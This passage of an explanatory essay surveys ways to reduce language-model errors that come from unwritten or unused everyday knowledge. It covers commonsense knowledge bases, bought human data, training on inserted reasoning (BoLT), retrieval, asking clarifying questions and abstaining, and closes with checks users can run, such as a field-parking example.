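A model's answer usually reads equally well whether it rests on a thousand studies or two. An answer about vilazodone based only on the journals could describe two real trials correctly, with no sign that five others exist. Someone who searched for the trials themselves might notice how few there were. A confident tone can also influence people. One of Bean's participants explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

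People who need advice are often the least able to spot what is missing from it. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while beginners may not know what a complete answer would contain. The participant who was told to lie down in a dark room could not have known that someone else had described the same symptoms and been sent to hospital.

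Results can reveal bad advice if they come soon enough. In the laboratory trial, participants could see within days whether their cells had died. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models were less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Frustration with the work was similar in both groups, so the difference probably came from experience with the models' advice.

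But a failed experiment doesn't show which step was wrong, and many participants were still using the wrong materials on their last attempt. Results outside a laboratory may be even less informative. A patient who feels better after taking an antidepressant can't tell whether a placebo would have worked as well. If a government escalates on a model's advice and the other side backs down, nobody will find out whether a phone call would have been enough.

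## What reduces these errors?

The remedy depends on the cause of the error. Telling a model to think harder will not supply a fact that was missing from its training data, and another encyclopedia will do little if the model has already learned the fact but fails to use it. The table matches each error with the remedies that could plausibly fix it.

| Error | What could fix it |
|---|---|
| Wrong frequency | Measured figures, either in training or supplied with the question |
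| Missing knowledge that somebody has | Getting people to write it down or record it, looking it up, or asking the user |
| Missing knowledge that nobody involved has | Saying "I don't know" |
| Unused knowledge | Training on the reasoning that writers leave out, or a check that brings the fact up |

### Writing the obvious down

Long before today's language models, people tried writing these facts down directly, as in the hand-built knowledge base Cyc. Later, Open Mind Common Sense collected such facts from the public, and another collection, ConceptNet, drew on it. One sentence in ConceptNet correctly states that a trash container and a clock can both be found in a school, but it doesn't indicate how typical either one is.

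Romero and Razniewski observe that large collections of everyday facts now seldom lack relevant statements. One collection, which a program extracted from web pages, has 2,800 statements about elephants. Ranking statements by how typical they are is harder. For a lion, for example, drinking water should rank above attacking a person.

In one study, researchers trained BERT further on books for small children, which state everyday facts more often than web text does. When filling in a missing word in simple statements, its first guess was then right 10.6% of the time on one set, up from 9.1%, and 37.4% on another, up from 32.7%. On statements from ConceptNet it got slightly worse. Some of the gain may come from learning the books' style. For the word after "Bears", the original BERT suggested "Club" and an exclamation mark, while the retrained one suggested "bite", "eat" and "walk". BERT's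 original training text presumably already included the fact that bears eat, so the books may mainly have taught it to predict short, plain sentences.

Experts can also supply facts for a particular job. *FRIDA to the Rescue!* (2025) used expert knowledge about disaster response to generate training examples, which substantially improved four small models. Examples about the physical properties of objects helped most, and models trained only on those did better than models trained on the whole set. However, the training examples and test questions both came from templates, so some of the improvement could be due to familiarity with the format.

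Having a model write the missing text is cheaper, but *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* warns that models leave out much the same things as people do unless told to include them. Asking for one kind of omitted fact doesn't bring out the others, so whoever writes the instructions has to know what is missing.

### Buying and recording people's work

AI companies now spend heavily on knowledge that isn't on the web. Recruiters offer civil rights lawyers $400 an hour to help teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, which sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day.

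Some of the purchased data is work that people have already done. In January 2026, OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* adds that contractors had to include the original request. The request could be the most useful part, because managers leave a lot unsaid in their requests, and the finished work shows how an experienced person understood them.

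Meta went further in April 2026 and began installing software on American employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. It told staff in a memo that its models struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. People rarely describe how they open a dropdown menu, so recording them is a sensible way to fill that gap. But recordings also capture things that people have good reason to keep private. Meta paused the programme in June after leaving sensitive data exposed (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). Employees had also protested against it (Business Standard, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*).

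Recordings suit knowledge that is too trivial to mention or too hard to put into words. As with the maths tutors, they may also capture what experts leave out of their explanations. But a log of clicks doesn't include the phone call that led to them. OpenAI's contractors also had to remove confidential material before uploading, which probably took out many of the local and secret facts. The companies' spending shows that they expect these collections to help, but there seem to be no public figures for how much any of them improves a model.

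### Putting back what the writer was thinking

Writers leave out reasoning as well as facts. A web page may tell readers to subtract the average from their data before an analysis without saying why, because the intended readers already know. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) trained a model on text with the missing reasoning added.

Researchers cut web pages about mathematics into pieces of roughly eight sentences. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote out the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each piece. The researchers then trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the pieces and these thoughts, placing each thought before or after its piece at random. This trained the model to use the thought to predict the text when the thought came first, and to work out the thought when the text came first.

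The table compares this with other ways of using the same training budget, 8 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

| Training text | Competition problems (MATH) | School word problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| A small set of pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Different pages throughout | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| The small set, rewritten to include reasoning | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The small set, with separate thoughts added | 25.4% | 33.6% |

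The model that read different pages throughout saw nearly 17 times as much original text as the small set contained, but did far worse than the model with added thoughts. Some of the benefit must come from GPT-4o-mini, which is much better at mathematics than the model being trained. But GPT-4o-mini also rewrote the text for the third row, so keeping the thoughts separate from the text seems to matter too.

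Ruan and colleagues then developed a method called BoLT, in which the model needs outside help only at the start.

1. Train the model on a small set of pages with thoughts written by GPT-4o-mini.
2. For each piece of text in a larger set, have the model write four possible thoughts.
3. Give each thought a weight, using the formula below.
4. Pick one of the four at random, with chances proportional to the weights.
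5. Train on the larger set with the chosen thoughts added, and repeat from step 2 with the improved model.

The weight is:

> w = p(thought, then text) ÷ q(thought, given the text)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the thought followed by the text when it has seen only the earlier part of the page, and q is the probability that it writes that thought once it has seen the text.

In an example with invented numbers, the sentence "I forgot my umbrella and got soaked" has only two candidate thoughts, that it was raining and that umbrellas are often black. The model gives each thought a 10% chance beforehand, and the sentence has a 20% chance of following the first and a 1% chance of following the second. The values of p are then 0.02 and 0.001. If q is 0.5 for the rain and 0.1 for the colour, the weights p/q are 0.04 and 0.01, so the model keeps the thought about rain four times out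 of five. Dividing by q corrects for the model proposing the rain more often.

Scores on the competition problems rose over three rounds, and the resulting models clearly beat models trained for the same amount on the plain pages. Choosing from more candidates, up to eight, also helped. Scores on the school word problems fell from round to round but stayed above those of models trained on the plain pages. This decline disappeared once the models had practised on similar problems.

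Later work tried the idea on larger models and more text. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) reports gains with up to 100 billion training tokens, especially on reasoning tasks. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that inserting thoughts also improved models' prediction of new text more than simple rephrasing did, but cautions that some of this gain may have come from the more powerful model that wrote the thoughts.

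Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, added thoughts to general and mathematical web text and trained Llama-3-8B on it, then rewarded the model for thoughts that helped it continue a passage. After a final stage of practice on maths problems, the model averaged 38% on five reasoning tests, compared with 16% when it trained further on plain web text instead and 12% when it went straight to the maths problems. Qwen3-8B, which started out much stronger, hardly improved, averaging 59.0% without the method and 59.5% with it before the final practice. Models that have already trained heavily on written-out reasoning may gain little from this method.

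Nobody seems to have tested whether inserted thoughts stop a model from overlooking the obvious in everyday advice. They might help with unused knowledge, since a model often trained on "we drove to the car wash" next to a note that the car has to be there gets practice at applying the condition. They are less promising for missing knowledge, because the model writing the thoughts can add only what it has already learned or can infer. BoLT also favours thoughts that make the text easier to predict, so it would not help with a fact that no writing depends on. If the model misjudges how common something is, it may write the mistake into its own training data. Ruan and colleagues warn more generally that repeated rounds could amplify a model's biases.

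### Looking it up

Developers can also supply the fact with the question, without changing the model. In retrieval, a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. This suits rare figures and recent changes. Adding information to the prompt helped in the tests on disease statistics and Vietnam's new provinces, but the model did not have to find the right page itself in either case.

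A search of public pages can't find facts that nobody has posted. It may find this month's exchange rate but miss which of two village roads floods first. Retrieved text can also make a model less cautious. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models given such text were less likely to ask a question or say they needed more information, whether or not the user's question was ambiguous. This may be because models mistake a page on the right subject for an answer.

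A company's documents can supply local facts if somebody has written them down. An agent could help with that by interviewing staff, as in the simulations by Zuin and colleagues. Their agent started with only the name and column headings of a data table. After each answer, it updated its description of the table and based its next question on the gaps that remained.

### Asking the user

The person asking often has the missing fact and would supply it if the model asked. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) tested this using requests with important details removed. Two people reviewed 100 of these requests and judged that at least 96% called for a question before any answer. Without instructions to ask, the model Qwen3.5-27B asked a question first in about 2% of cases. The gap is large, although the two people had the advantage of seeing the complete request next to the vague one, so they knew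 what was missing.

Models often answer ambiguous or incomplete questions even when they can recognise the problem. *Knowing but Not Showing* found that they can identify an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when asked to answer it. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) gave reasoning models maths problems that lacked a premise or the goal. Even when the prompt explicitly mentioned that they could ask for information, they did so only about half the time, though their questions were usually about the missing piece. Here too, models fail to use knowledge they have, so training may be able to fix the problem.

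*When and What to Ask* (2026) supports that view. It turns ordinary test questions into conversations in which the model gets the missing details only if it asks for them. Training that rewarded models for covering a checklist of those details improved their questions and their final answers.

A model that asks questions can still miss the one that matters, because it won't ask about something it has never considered, such as where the car is. *Asking but Missing* (2026) tested models on requests to analyse data, which leave several decisions open. When models went wrong, most of their questions were about decisions that really were open, but they had often failed to ask about others. Between 69% and 78% of all questions were about the user's preferences, and most seemed to check an assumption the model had already made.

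### Saying "I don't know"

If neither the model nor the user has the fact, the model should decline to answer or say how unsure it is. Researchers measure this with coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right. Suppose a model would get 60 out of 100 questions right. Its selective accuracy would stay at about 60% if it withheld ten answers at random, but would rise to 67% if it withheld ten wrong ones.

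In Qian and colleagues' test of dated American statistics, GPT-5's accuracy would have risen from about 74% to 95% if it had answered only when it claimed to know the value. But it would also have withheld about 380 right answers for every 1,000 questions. Qwen3-8B would have gained almost nothing. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may judge their own knowledge better.

Tan and colleagues trained models to review each answer after writing it and state their confidence. On tests unlike those used in training, this raised selective accuracy by an average of five percentage points while the models still answered 90% of the questions. The method may do less for rare facts, because reviewing an answer can reveal a mistake in a calculation but not a wrong birthday.

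Scoring can also discourage guessing. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and "I don't know" scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Developers could use such a rule in training, with a bigger penalty where mistakes do more harm.

### Three questions for a user

Someone using a model can't change its training, but can check whether an answer is likely to depend on something unwritten.

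1. Would someone who knew this have written it, publicly and recently? If not, the model is probably inferring it from similar cases, and the user should ask a person who knows or go and look.
2. Does the answer change when the condition is removed? The user can ask twice, in separate conversations, changing only the fact that ought to decide the matter. If the advice stays the same, the model is not using that fact.
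3. Who would see the error, and when? If nobody would notice until it was too late, the user needs a check beforehand.

The second question works only if the user has thought of the condition. Asking the model to list conditions may produce a few, but it is not a reliable substitute for the user thinking of them.

Suppose a couple are holding their wedding in a farmer's field in April, and a model tells them that 60 guests can park on the grass. Whether they can depends on how soft the ground gets in spring. The farmer knows this but has probably never put it on a website, so the couple should ask the farmer.

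Users can also ask the model twice more about parking on the field, once saying it is on well-drained gravel and once saying it is on clay at the bottom of a hill. If the model recommends parking on the grass both times, its original advice wasn't based on the ground. If the advice changes, the model is taking the ground into account, but it still has no information about which description fits this field.

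Somebody should test the grass by driving a car onto it after a wet day in early April, while there is still time to arrange parking elsewhere. Otherwise, guests would be the first to discover a mistake, when they try to drive home at midnight.
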